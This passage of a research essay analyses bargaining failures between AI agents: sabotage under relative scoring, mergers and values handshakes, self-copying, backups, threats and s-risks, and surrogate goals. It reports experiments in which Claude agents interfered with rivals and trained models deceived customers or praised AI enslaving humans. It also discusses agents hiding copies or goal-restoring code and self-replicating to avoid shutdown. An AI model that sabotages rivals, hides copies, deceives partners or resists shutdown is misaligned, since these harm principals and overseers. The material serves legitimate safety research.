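Even reviewers outside the rings could gain by marking down a rival's paper, because the conference accepted papers by rank. A developer creates the same incentive by scoring agents against each other. Suppose agents A and B would each score 50 on a task, and each can give up 1 point to lower the other's score by 10. The table lists A's score first.

| | B does its own work | B sabotages A |
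|---|---|---|
| **A does its own work** | 50, 50 | 40, 49 |
| **A sabotages B** | 49, 40 | 39, 39 |

If the developer rewards each agent for its own score, sabotage always lowers an agent's score by 1 point. If the developer instead keeps whichever agent scores higher, an agent that sabotages beats one that doesn't by 49 to 40. After enough rounds of selection, only saboteurs are left, and they score 39 each.

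Rewards need not be wholly relative to have this effect. In one of Kanchi's experiments, an agent with score *S*<sub>A</sub> and a rival with score *S*<sub>B</sub> had the reward

(1 − *λ*)*S*<sub>A</sub> + *λ*[50 + (*S*<sub>A</sub> − *S*<sub>B</sub>)/2],

where *λ* is the weight on the comparison. In the example, sabotage lowers A's own score by 1 and raises half of its lead by 4.5, so it pays whenever *λ* is above 18 per cent.

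Having more rivals reduces the incentive to harm any one of them. Suppose A is scored against the average of ten rivals and loses 1 point by taking 10 from one of them. The average also falls by 1, so A gains nothing. *Prejudice driven spite* (2025), an evolutionary model, likewise found that spite becomes rarer in larger populations when selection is strong. But an attack that hits every rival at once, such as flooding a shared queue, is as beneficial against a hundred rivals as against one. Oesterheld adds in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* that if only two entrants have a real chance of winning a large tournament, each still gains by harming the other. He suggests splitting the entrants into two groups, so that each agent plays only against the other group but is ranked only within its own, and harming an opponent doesn't improve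 its rank.

Training agents on relative scores could give them a lasting preference for harming others, one of the conflict-prone preferences discussed earlier. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton argue in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* that if harming others reliably leads to reward, an agent may come to value the harm for its own sake. They recommend selecting agents on absolute performance instead. They want agents to keep some willingness to harm, since agents sometimes need to punish those that break agreements, but they admit that distinguishing justified punishment from spite will require better tests than exist now.

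Experiments support parts of this argument. Three models never interfered with their rival's work until Kanchi told them that their reward depended on beating the other agent. They then interfered in 3 to 20 of 52 episodes, but only when the software listed interference among their options. The increase was statistically clear only for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 did not interfere in any of 100 episodes. However, the experiment only prompted these agents and did not train them.

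Training for competitive success can change how a model behaves. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3 per cent rise in sales came with 14 per cent more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Selection can also affect agents that do not know what is being rewarded. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), agents in one condition came to write less and answer less accurately, although nobody had told them how the market paid them.

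In El and Zou's study, the agents harmed their audience, not their competitors, and neither study shows agents learning to hurt a rival when doing so also hurts themselves. An experiment could test this by training one set of agents on their own scores and another on their lead over an opponent, then giving both a chance to sabotage a stranger when they would gain nothing from it. Even if developers score their own agents on absolute results, customers will compare competing agents and choose the one that wins.

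## How copying and merging change the bargaining

In the disputes so far, the number of parties was fixed during bargaining. Software agents could change it by copying themselves or merging. An agent with access to spare hardware can start copies of itself within minutes, and two agents might shut down and leave everything to a single successor. Either move could settle one dispute but start another, over who counts as a party after copying or over how much the successor should care about each side's goals after a merger.

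### Merging into one successor

In the mailing-list post *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) first compares two ways for companies to cooperate. Two firms can trade, but then they have to haggle and enforce their contracts, and some good deals will fall through because each side hides information. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the merged firm has the permanent expense of keeping its managers and staff working for the owners.

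Two AI agents might avoid having to keep checking on each other by building a third agent to pursue a weighted average of their goals, then giving it all their information and assets. Dai argues that each side would need to check the new agent only once, while they were building it.

Other writers call this a values handshake. LessWrong's *values handshakes* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who imagined one AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another that wants thumbtacks. If both know the paperclip AI has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, they can replace themselves with a successor that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix.

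Agents A and B could do the same with their 100 units of computing. Fighting is worth 50 units to A and 30 to B, so a settlement saves 20. If they split the saving equally, the successor devotes 60 units to A's goals and 40 to B's. This is the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. If A's goals get *x* units, the product is (*x* − 50)(70 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is 60.

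The agents could also divide the pool 60–40 and stay separate, but a merger can do better. Suppose that half of the machines run A's kind of job at double speed and the other half run B's kind at double speed. If the agents split each half equally, each gets 75 units of work done. If each takes the half that suits it, each gets 100. Separate agents could also find this trade, but they might hide which machines they value to get a better deal. A successor would have no reason to hide this because it would have no one to bargain with over the machines.

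Merging also deals with the problem of shifting power. In an earlier example, A attacked because B would soon get an upgrade and would then have no reason to stay generous. If they merge first, the upgrade belongs to their successor. B gives up the stronger position it would have had next week, but the 40 units it gets from merging are better than the 30 it could expect if A attacked. Clifton therefore lists the handshake among the ways advanced AI systems could bind themselves to a treaty.

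### What the weights do

A successor that puts a weight of 0.6 on A's goals and 0.4 on B's will give A all 100 units of computing if every unit is equally useful to whoever gets it, because moving one from B's job to A's adds 0.6 to the weighted total and removes 0.4. It will divide the computing 60–40 only if extra units lose value in a particular way, for example if each doubling of an agent's computing is worth the same amount to that agent.

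Dai noticed a similar problem in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008). Suppose two AIs each care only about getting at least 60 per cent of the universe. If they merge into a successor that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, it will pursue whichever goal is slightly easier to achieve. The AI with the harder goal can predict this, so it refuses to merge. Both AIs might accept a fair lottery, but the successor would have no reason to hold one, because a coin toss between two goals is never worth more to it than the better goal.

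The agents can avoid this problem by writing the division, or the odds of a lottery, into the successor's design. The successor would then carry out a treaty, which is less ambitious than blending two sets of goals into one.

### Bargaining over the weights

An equal split of the savings is only one reasonable rule. In Alexander's example, the mixture matches each side's chance of winning. For A and B, this gives the same result as an equal split because both would lose 10 units by fighting. If B would lose 20, fighting would be worth 50 to A and 20 to B, and an equal split of the savings would give A 65 units. Matching the chance of winning would still give A 60. The agents would then have 5 units to argue about and would have to agree on a standard of fairness before they could merge.

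A party may also lie about how well it would do without a deal to get more weight in the joint system, as Critch (2017) points out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*. If A convinces B that fighting would cost A nothing, and so a fight is worth 60 units to A, the apparent saving falls to 10 and A's share rises to 65. Each unit of exaggeration gains A half a unit. But if both sides exaggerate by 12 units, their claims add up to 104 and a merger no longer appears worthwhile to either side.

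Parties that cannot fight do badly under this rule. If A were certain to win, a fight would be worth 90 to A and −10 to B, and an equal split of the savings would give A the whole pool. A merger between powerful agents could therefore end their conflict and leave nothing for people who could not resist, unless one of the agents already gave weight to those people's interests.

### Checking the successor

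Dai thought it would be much easier to verify a new agent than to prove what code an existing one is running. That is plausible if both sides write the new agent's program line by line, but less reassuring if the agent is a neural network, because two developers could watch every step of its training and still not know how it will behave in a situation they never tested.

Each side must also check that the other has handed everything over. B could join the merger while a hidden copy of B stays outside with some of its assets. Companies can hide assets too, but a founder who sells a firm cannot leave behind a hidden copy of themselves to compete with it.

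Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describe another way to cheat. An agent could adopt new goals to win its partners' trust and hide a piece of code that later restores the old ones. Both the partners and the agent itself would have reason to search for this code. The agent would want to find it because a return to the old goals would be a disaster by the standards of the new ones. The resources spent on these searches reduce what anyone gains by changing goals.

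If agents cannot build a successor, Dai suggests that they could rewrite their own goals to match, with a trusted third party verifying the change. Groups could keep merging this way until only two were left, because there would then be no third party to verify the change. Merging by building successors has no such limit, and Dai thinks it might leave a single agent in control.

That would end conflict between agents, but it might not be safe for people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that every powerful AI system has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats the rest, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. If many systems survive, about a tenth of them will share humanity's values, which they think is probably safer as long as the systems are not constantly at war. A merger could resemble either case. If the friendly tenth held a tenth of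 the bargaining power, a successor bound to a fixed division would devote a tenth of its resources to human goals, but one that maximised a weighted total might devote none.

### Parties with different beliefs

Even honest parties can find it hard to choose weights if they disagree about the world. In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will find a cake and decide who gets it. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice thinks the cake has a 90 per cent chance of looking red to the robot's sensors and a 10 per cent chance of looking green, while Bob believes the reverse.

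If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. Both would prefer a robot that gives the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green, because each is 90% sure of the color that favors them and so expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. This is in effect a bet, and a robot that gives their interests fixed weights can't carry it out. With equal weights, for instance, the robot values splitting the cake at 20 and giving it all to one person at 15, so it always cuts the cake in half.

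Critch proved that a joint system can use every such bargain only if it judges each side's interests by that side's own beliefs. It must also multiply each side's weight by the probability that side had given to what the system then observes. If the robot starts with equal weights and sees red, the weights become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, so a whole cake for Alice now counts as 27 and an equal split as 20. If Alice and Bob had held the same beliefs, the weights would never have changed.

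Dai had described how merging can fail without this rule. Two AIs find a safe, and each is 90 per cent sure of a different combination. Trying a combination costs a dollar, and each AI alone would pay that to try its own guess. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45 per cent chance and decide that neither was worth a dollar, so both AIs would rather stay separate. Under Critch's rule, the successor could judge each guess by the beliefs of the AI that made it, and try both.

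This efficient arrangement can leave one side with almost no influence. Suppose that A and B merge with weights of 60 and 40, and that A had given each of the next five events twice the probability that B had. The ratio of A's weight to B's grows from 1.5 to 48, which leaves B with about 2 per cent of the total. B accepted these terms because it expected its predictions to be right, but it now has a strong reason to leave the agreement if it still can.

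Critch also assumes that each side knows exactly what the other believes and still disagrees. If Alice suspects that Bob has seen something she hasn't, she should want his information more than a bet against him, and might give up some weight to get it. But Bob might gain by misreporting what he believes, and Critch leaves to later work the problem of keeping both sides honest. Parties that find the negotiation too difficult can use separate systems instead, which may then compete. Critch warns that between states, this could mean an arms race.

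### Changing one's own goals to get a better deal

An agent that can rewrite its goals can do so without merging with another agent. Miller and colleagues give the example of two agents that must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one of them visibly changes its goals so that it would hate to receive less than $80, the other does best to accept $20. If both make the same change, neither gets anything.

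This is the problem of incompatible commitments again, made harder because neither agent now wants to give way. Miller and colleagues think an agent would normally make such a change only if it expected the change to advance its old goals, if it cared how others treated it, and if others could see at least part of what it wanted. An agent far stronger than all the others would therefore have little reason to make one.

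The ability to change goals can also damage trust. Breaking a promise usually harms an agent's reputation, but an agent that can change its goals could repair the damage by visibly rewriting itself to value honesty. Knowing this, others would trust its good record less to begin with. If such a rewrite were easy, they might also take an agent's failure to make it as a sign of dishonesty.

An agent that changes its goals to join an alliance also risks losing its original goals. Miller and colleagues imagine that a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser agree to value the two products equally. A third AI, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree because, under their shared goals, the extra thumbtacks that all three could make together would outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The former paperclip maximiser now opposes paperclips.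 It could have prevented this by committing in advance to refuse any later change that would be a loss by its original goals, but each such restriction limits the deals it can make.

Principals can already do a crude version of this by telling a language-model agent never to accept less than 80 per cent. In the road-sharing experiment described earlier, two agents with aggressive instructions reached agreement in only 32 per cent of negotiations. But an instruction is easy to change, so a rival has less reason to believe it will last.

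### Copies as inspectors

Copying could help agents exchange the facts they need for a deal without giving away everything else. In Clifton's proposal, the agents make copies of themselves and let the copies inspect one another. For A and B, this might work as follows:

1. Each agent sends a copy of itself to a machine that neither side controls.
2. The copies examine each other, including any secret technology that affects who would win.
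3. The machine releases only the agreed result, such as A's 60 per cent chance of winning.
4. The machine deletes both copies, along with whatever they learned.

If A and B run on the same model, they have the same weights, so each mainly needs to inspect the other's instructions and notes. This is much easier than understanding an unfamiliar network. But B would still have to prove that the copy it sent was faithful, because it could have removed an instruction to betray A or added false evidence of its own strength.

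The neutral machine matters because if A held B's copy, A could make it thousands of offers, restart it after each one and find the lowest it would accept. Since fighting is worth 30 units to B, A would then demand nearly 70. Miller and colleagues suggest a program that examines the agents' code and reveals only their goals. This would prevent such exploitation only if the goals did not show how far each agent would give way.

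Some agents would do better if nobody could inspect them. In another example from Miller and colleagues, an agent has to defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker that knows the castle is strong leaves it alone, and one that knows it is weak destroys it. An attacker that doesn't know which it is only raids the fields. Suppose the agent loses 100 if the castle is destroyed and 20 if the fields are raided. An agent that can't lie loses 50 on average, because even its silence reveals a weak castle. An agent that everyone knows to be a liar loses only 20. Such an agent would agree to an inspection only after the other side made a promise about how it would use the results.

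### Copying to gain a larger share

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that an AI system, unlike a person, can replicate itself as many times as its computing resources allow. This undermines any rule that gives every agent an equal share. If A and B are the only agents, each gets 50 per cent. If A turns itself into ten agents, its side gets ten of eleven shares, or 91 per cent. B has the same reason to make copies, and if it also turns itself into ten agents, each side is back at 50 per cent, with 20 agents to run instead of two.

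The waste can exceed that of a fight. Suppose that the pool is 100 units and each agent uses up 1 unit just by running. If A's side has *n* agents and B's has *m*, A's side ends up with

100*n*/(*n* + *m*) − *n*.

Once each side has 25 agents, neither can gain by changing its number. Each side then receives 50 units and spends 25 on running its agents, so together they keep 50, less than the 80 they would have kept by fighting. With ten principals instead of two, each would run nine agents, receive 10 units and keep 1. No agent has attacked another, so this is a bargaining failure without conflict in the narrow sense.

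Making copies more expensive does not necessarily help. If each agent uses 5 units, both sides stop at five agents, but each side still uses 25 units. A side has no reason to add a second agent only if that agent would use more than about 17 units, which is the amount it would add to the side's share. Charging a fee for each copy works better than making copies use more resources, because the platform can use the money or return it to the principals.

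Giving each agent an equal share also discourages merging. If two of three equal agents merge, their combined share drops from 67 per cent to 50. Majority voting has a similar weakness, because it also depends on the number of agents. If a platform makes a deal binding once most agents accept it, as in the earlier remedy for hold-outs, whichever party can produce most of the agents controls the outcome.

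The obvious remedy is to give shares to principals and let each divide its own among as many agents as it likes. A company with a thousand agents then has no more claim on the server than a company with one. The platform must know whom each agent works for, or a principal could pose as ten customers. Verifying identity would stop the simplest version of this, but it would be less effective against a firm that sets up ten legally registered subsidiaries.

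Equal shares for principals may not be fair either, since a hospital may need more computing than someone sorting photographs. The platform could instead allocate shares by payment or by the hardware each principal contributes. This favours the rich, but a principal could not get a larger share by copying an agent, and so would have no reason to fill the server with copies.

### Backups and the gain from striking first

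A copy stored elsewhere can make a surprise attack less useful. In an earlier version of the dispute, A would win with probability 0.75 if it attacked first and 0.45 if B did. This gap of 30 percentage points was larger than the combined losses from fighting, 20 units out of 100, so no division was better for both sides than attacking first. Suppose backups sometimes cancel the effect of surprise and return A's chance of winning to 0.6. If they work more than a third of the time, the gap falls below 20 points and some divisions become better for both sides than attacking first.

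In a model by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, the first powerful AI system can disable a later one if preparing an attack takes less time than the later system's delay plus the time it needs to prepare a defence. If the later system is 15 days behind and needs 3 days to prepare a defence, an attack that takes 30 days to prepare comes too late. If it is 60 days behind, an attack that takes 6 days to prepare succeeds even if the defence takes no time. Backups would shorten the time needed for defence, but only if the later system has made them before the attack.

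Several backups should be harder to destroy than one. If an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding each of ten copies, independently of the others, it has only a 35 per cent chance of finding them all. But copies that run the same software share its flaws, so an attacker that can break into one may be able to break into all the others it can reach.

Federal News Network's *The new cyber deterrent isn't a weapon, it's cyber recovery* (2026), an opinion article about military networks, argues, without presenting data, that reliable recovery deters attackers by making them doubt that they can succeed. Nuclear deterrence relies more on the threat of punishment. It uses what 80,000 Hours calls second-strike capability, a state's capacity to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating strike of its own. An AI agent's backup denies the attacker a gain if it resumes the agent's old work. It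 could deter more strongly if it also retaliated, but it would then risk continuing a war that its principal wants to end.

Backups can also make attacking more attractive by reducing what an agent loses if the attack fails. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, an agent that loses nothing by a failed attack will attack if it sees any chance of success. Suppose backups halve what each side loses by fighting, from 10 units to 5. The settlement range in the original dispute then shrinks from 20 units to 10. In the version with a first-strike advantage, backups must now cancel the effect of surprise more than two thirds of the time to make peace possible. A group that can replace its members from saved copies, like the superorganisms discussed earlier, may be especially willing to risk losing them.

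It therefore matters who holds the backups. A copy that a rival can't reach may be beyond its owner's reach too, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* treats the ability to self-replicate as something that would help an AI system avoid shutdown. If the owner or the platform keeps the copies instead, an attacked agent can still recover, and people decide whether to restore it.

### Separate systems or a joint one

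Developers could make some of these choices before their agents meet. Torges compares two approaches. Developers could build separate systems that bargain in compatible ways, for example by agreeing on the rewards and environments they use in training. Or they could build one system together, through anything from a shared engineering project to a full merger of their companies.

A joint system avoids bargaining between AI systems, provided that every relevant developer takes part. Torges thinks that the developers would also find it harder to back out and would have no reason to race each other. But they would still have to agree on whose goals the system serves and how it balances them, which is the problem of weights again. They would also have to decide who may correct the system or shut it down. The developers would have these disputes instead of their agents, and could at least have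 them before anything dangerous exists.

Torges finds it unclear whether developers would build a joint system or keep their systems separate. If only a few companies matter and they care about how much is at stake, Torges expects them to have strong reasons to build a joint system. But governing one would be difficult, which weakly suggests that developers will keep their systems separate. Two teams would need a common administration, and adding more developers would make this rapidly harder. Countries have shared projects such as CERN, the European physics laboratory, and the supersonic airliner Concorde, but mainly to share the cost. Torges knows of no case where the parties merged to solve a coordination problem. They usually agree on common standards instead.

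Torges says standards largely enforce themselves because a developer that departs from them also hurts itself. This is convincing for something like a shared message format, but less so for a rule about how much an agent may demand. If every other agent accepts a 60–40 split, a developer can gain by quietly building one that insists on 60 percent. Developers would need some way to test each other's systems, and Torges suggests tournaments between laboratories or trials against existing systems in a closed environment before release.

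Compatibility might also come about without an agreement if a third party sold a bargaining module good enough for every developer to use. Using the same training method would not be enough because, as Torges notes, random differences at the start of training can lead to incompatible ways of bargaining.

### One provider for rival customers

Customers of one AI company may already be able to use something like that module. If two rival firms run their agents on the same provider's servers, the provider can identify each agent's principal, which prevents anyone from gaining shares by copying agents. The provider could also act as the neutral machine in Clifton's proposal. It would read both agents' instructions and evidence, work out that the computing should be split 60–40, and tell each side only the result. Neither side would have to trust the other's copy, because the provider runs the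 originals.

Hammond and colleagues agree that AI systems could help settle conflicts by finding solutions, mediating and monitoring agreements. They add that the same selfish incentives that cause a conflict may lead people to adopt AI systems to gain an advantage over their rivals. A customer seeking such an advantage may not want a neutral arbiter, and could switch to a provider whose agents push harder for its interests.

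The arbiter can only help when both sides use the same provider. If three providers have 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the market, and disputes arise between customers at random, both sides will have the same provider in 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 38 per cent of disputes. A single provider would need about 95 per cent of the market to serve both sides in 90 per cent of disputes. When the two sides use different providers, those providers would have to bargain with each other or accept an outside authority.

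A company with 95 per cent of the market would know the secrets and limits of nearly every firm that used its agents. It could favour its biggest customers, or its own products where it competed with them. It could help rival sellers keep their prices high and describe this as settling a dispute. A government that wanted to control many industries would need to pressure only one company. Even an honest provider could do great harm by accident, since a flaw in its rule for dividing resources would affect every dispute it handled.

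The provider need not hold all of this power. An independent body could write the rules and hear appeals, and after each settlement the provider could delete what it had learned. Customers could also insist on the right to take their instructions and records to another company. But easier switching also makes it easier for a customer that expects to lose to avoid arbitration, unless it has agreed in advance to accept the result.

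## How conflict between AI agents could lead to suffering on a vast scale

The experiments with present-day agents put computing time, money and half-finished code at risk. In a dispute between far more powerful agents, one side's best way to hurt or outcompete the other might be to make large numbers of minds suffer. Much of the research on this possibility comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a British charity that studies how to reduce s-risks from advanced AI.

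In an older overview of its work, the Center on Long-Term Risk wrote that several "agential" s-risks, in which agents cause great suffering on purpose, are among the largest s-risks in expectation. Expected suffering is the probability of an outcome multiplied by the amount of suffering it would cause, so an unlikely outcome can rank high if it would be bad enough. A one-in-10,000 chance of a billion units of suffering equals 100,000 expected units, ten times as much as a one-in-ten chance of 100,000 units.

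Deliberate harm could be larger than accidental harm because an agent that values suffering, or uses it as a threat, may have a reason to increase it, while an agent that causes suffering by accident has no reason to cause more than its aim involves. CLR argues only briefly for its view that conflict, and preferences that favour conflict, are among the most plausible ways for astronomical suffering to come about. It acknowledges that "some very smart people disagree" that catastrophic conflict is likely, and assumes for the rest of the overview that the chance is high enough to matter.

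The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) still gives priority to deliberate harm, but it no longer ties this so closely to conflict. Its *2025 Plans* described conflict as a major risk factor on which CLR had "long focused". By December 2025, its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* described malicious personas as especially concerning (a persona is a bundle of traits that tend to occur together in a model). CLR's *Model Persona Research Agenda* keeps the deliberate creation of suffering as the main concern and adds motives that can arise without conflict, such as sadism. According to its *Summer Update 2026*, CLR narrowed its experimental work to malevolent personas in mid-2026, while its theoretical work continued to deal with conflict.

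The persona agenda does not repeat the claim about the largest s-risks or give a probability. It says no specific path to catastrophe "stands out as particularly likely".

### What would have to be true

Suffering on this scale would require an agent or group of agents that controls vast resources, and an enormous number of minds that can suffer. These minds could belong to people or animals, but the largest scenarios mostly involve digital minds, because software is easy to copy. Whether software can suffer is an open question. The suffering would also occur only if someone had a motive for actions that cause it and no one else was both able and willing to stop them.

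These conditions take a different form on each of three routes from conflict to suffering.

| | Threats carried out | Agents that value harm | By-product of war or competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Enough to threaten a strong rival | Enough to act unopposed | Spread among the competitors |
| Minds that can suffer | Ones the rival cares about | Any the agent can reach or create | Ones that do useful work or are in the way |
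| Motive | To win a concession | The harm itself | To win, with indifference to the suffering |
| No effective restraint | The threat fails and nothing releases the threatener from it | Nobody stronger objects | No treaty or authority sets a minimum standard |

### Threats that go wrong

An agent can end up causing suffering in which it has no interest:

1. A wants something from B, such as a share of B's resources.
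2. A looks for the harm that B would give up most to avoid. If B cares about the welfare of other minds, that harm may be their suffering.
3. A binds itself to cause the harm if B refuses.
4. B refuses, either because it has bound itself never to give in or because it thinks that A is bluffing.
5. A carries out the threat.

B may have good reason to refuse. Suppose B would lose 40 units by giving in and 100 if A carried out its threat. B should give in only if it thinks the threat is more than 40 per cent likely to be real. If A has truly committed itself to the threat but B puts the chance of that at 30 per cent, B refuses and A carries out the threat. As Torges argued, two capable agents can hold different beliefs of this kind without either making a reasoning mistake.

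The Center on Long-Term Risk also lists false alarms as a possible cause. An agent that has promised to punish a breach of an agreement may mistakenly detect one. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was false. A binding commitment to retaliate could prevent an agent from exercising such judgement.

The size of the threat is the weakest part of the argument. A only needs to threaten enough harm to make B concede, and a larger threat usually takes more resources to carry out. If B were certain that A would carry out the threat, just over 40 units of harm would be enough. But if B thought there was only a 1 per cent chance of that, A would have to threaten more than 4,000 units to get the same concession, and this would work only if B didn't find the larger threat even harder to believe.

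### Agents that value harm

If an agent values another's suffering for its own sake, no concession will satisfy it. It can cause suffering without a rival, a failed negotiation or a binding commitment, as long as it acquired the preference in training, kept it while becoming powerful, and is free to act on it.

The Center on Long-Term Risk draws on research into how spite and aggression evolved to suggest several possible origins for a preference for harming others. Agents that often punish others may come to value the punishment itself. A preference for harm can also show rivals that an agent will bear heavy losses to win a dispute. Harming outsiders can benefit a group, and harming competitors can improve an agent's relative position, as in the earlier examples of relative scoring. In each case, the preference could persist after the contest that made it useful has ended.

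Experiments have shown that training can produce hostility nobody intended. According to a summary on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained models on the narrow task of writing insecure code. When asked about unrelated subjects, some of the models then gave malicious advice and claimed that AI should enslave humans. In some cases, up to half of the answers were misaligned. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 15.9 per cent of the time after being trained only to express unpopular tastes in things like music and architecture.

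These results make it more plausible that a developer could accidentally create a malicious system. But giving a hostile answer to a question is very different from having a stable aim that guides an agent's actions over years. CLR has also studied whether training models on zero-sum games makes them spiteful in general, but had not published the results by December 2025.

The motive is the weakest part of this scenario. Clifton considers pure spite unlikely, and even a spiteful agent may only want its rival to lose, which it could achieve by destroying the rival's servers. CLR treats it as an open question how an AI system could come to prefer the kinds of harm that involve vast suffering. It studies the problem anyway because malice could make an outcome much worse than the destruction of everything valuable, whereas a misaligned system indifferent to others would not want to make them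 suffer.

### Suffering as a by-product

War or competition might also cause suffering that no agent wants. Suppose two groups of AI agents rely on digital workers that can suffer. The first group uses some of its resources to prevent this suffering and grows by 8 per cent a year, while the second uses none and grows by 10 per cent. If they start out equal, the second group will have 86 per cent of the total after a century. Both might prefer a treaty that made everyone protect their workers, but they would need some way to enforce it.

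Preparing for war, or trying to avoid one, could also cause suffering. Clifton thinks AI civilisations might need to run simulations to judge each other's willingness to fight, and these simulations could contain minds detailed enough to suffer.

Suffering as a by-product of competition requires neither malice nor failed negotiation, so the motive is easy to explain. The weakest assumption is that the most competitive minds would suffer. Distress may make a worker less productive, and both Shulman and the summaries of Bostrom's book describe selection for workers that accept or even enjoy their situation, so competition could also remove suffering. By-product suffering is also limited to whatever helps somebody compete, which is one reason to expect deliberate harm to be worse if it happens at all.

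### What numbers, copies and mergers change

Having many powerful agents makes it more likely that at least one is malicious. If each system independently has a 1 per cent chance of valuing harm, a group of 100 has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one that does. But that member may control only a hundredth of the resources, and the others can try to stop it, whereas a lone malicious system would control everything. The larger group is safer if its members can restrain one another, but more dangerous if a member with few resources can extort the rest with threats.

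Suffering could reach a vast scale because AI agents can be copied. Copies share their faults, so a malicious trait in one set of weights would appear in every instance, though a developer that found and removed the trait would fix them all. Backups weaken threats to destroy an agent because the agent can be restored, but they can't undo suffering, and a rival that steals a copy of a mind could hold it hostage.

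A merger ends threats between the parties, but until it happens, each has a reason to threaten the other to get better terms. In the earlier merger between A and B, an equal split of the savings gave A's goals 60 units and B's 40. Suppose A can threaten an action that would cut B's no-deal outcome from 30 to 10 without lowering A's own. An equal split of the savings would then give A's goals 70 units and B's 30, so A would gain from the threat without having to carry it out. If one party values harm, the successor might also inherit some of that preference, with no rival left to restrain it.

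### Objections to the case

The simplest objection is that A gains nothing by carrying out a threat once B has refused. This is true of a single dispute between agents that can change their minds. The objection is weaker if A has bound itself in advance or wants future rivals to take it seriously. The resources needed to carry out a threat do limit how much harm a threatener would choose, although an amount that looks enormous today might be small for a system that controls much of an economy.

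B could also adopt a policy of never giving in, which would leave A with no reason to threaten it. How well this works depends on how many threats it prevents. Suppose that B faces a threat in half of its encounters and gives in to nine out of ten threats. If its rivals carry out every threat that B refuses, they do so in 5 per cent of all encounters. If B always refuses, it no longer makes concessions, but its rivals carry out fewer threats only if they now make them in less than 5 per cent of encounters.

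A rival that can see B's policy and responds to incentives should give up, but it may not if it has already committed itself or doesn't believe B. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives this kind of clash as an example of conflict: one agent never gives in to threats, and another always carries them out.

One reason not to leave the problem to more capable AI systems, according to CLR, is that alignment might fail before such systems are available to help. It would then still matter whether the misaligned systems were prone to conflict. Preventing only the worst conflicts sounds easier than getting everything about an AI system right, but CLR admits that it may be harder to achieve in a system whose alignment has already failed.

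The most serious objection is that the subject is speculative. If power, minds that can suffer, motive and lack of restraint each have a 10 per cent chance, given the ones before, the chance of all four is one in 10,000. At 30 per cent each, it is 81 in 10,000. Nobody can justify one set of guesses over the other with present evidence. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk have themselves argued, in the 2025 paper *Bracketing Cluelessness*, for setting aside consequences when we have no idea which choice would be best for those affected. They think this favours working on nearer-term problems. Remedies are uncertain too, and the Center has developed tools for judging whether its own proposals might make things worse.

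Experiments in which AI agents fight over a server test whether agents misread a rival's intentions, escalate when they do, and can stop. These are a small part of the chain of events that could lead to vast suffering. The disputes are not evidence of s-risk, because the three Claude instances that sabotaged one another had no power beyond a few virtual machines and none used suffering as leverage. The auction in which agents named incompatible prices tests another part of the chain, since each agent had to guess how far the other would concede. A closer test would let agents make binding threats over small stakes and count how often the target mistakes a real threat for a bluff.

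### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is meant to make failed threats harmless. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) illustrates surrogate goals with a business dispute. Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising unless Bob leaves a local market. Bob could have instructed his AI agent beforehand to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertising. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way and at the same cost if she carries out the threat. If the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob's business is unharmed.

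If the threat is to cause suffering, the stand-in could be a computation that costs as much to run but involves no minds, such as Clifton's example of a simulation of clouds.

The possible benefit is large. Suppose rivals carry out threats against B's principal in 5 per cent of encounters, and each causes 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 units per encounter. If the threats instead target a harmless stand-in worth 10 units to the principal, the expected harm falls to 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 units.

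This assumes that the rivals bargain as before. In the earlier example, B gave in to threats in another 45 per cent of encounters. If B loses 40 units with each concession, it loses an average of 18 units per encounter to concessions, and the surrogate goal reduces its total expected loss from 68 to 18.5. But if its rivals now threaten it every time and demand 80 units, and B still gives in nine times out of ten, it loses an average of 72 units to concessions and 1 to failed threats. The total of 73 is higher than the 68 it would expect to lose without the surrogate goal.

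The rival must also believe that B's agent will act on the new goal. B's agent has to give up 40 units to protect something worth only 10 to its principal, so the principal will be tempted to tell it to ignore the threat. A rival that suspects this has good reason to threaten the real target instead.

Even if a rival believes B, it has no reason to target the stand-in rather than the real goal when both threats work equally well and cost the same. DiGiovanni's solution, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, is for B to care slightly more about the stand-in. A threat to burn $99 might then be as persuasive as a threat to spend $100 on advertisements. A bigger discount could compensate a rival that is not quite sure B will respond as promised. As an alternative, Oesterheld, Riché and their co-authors mention making B less willing to give in to threats against the real goal, but that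 could backfire if a rival fails to notice the stand-in.

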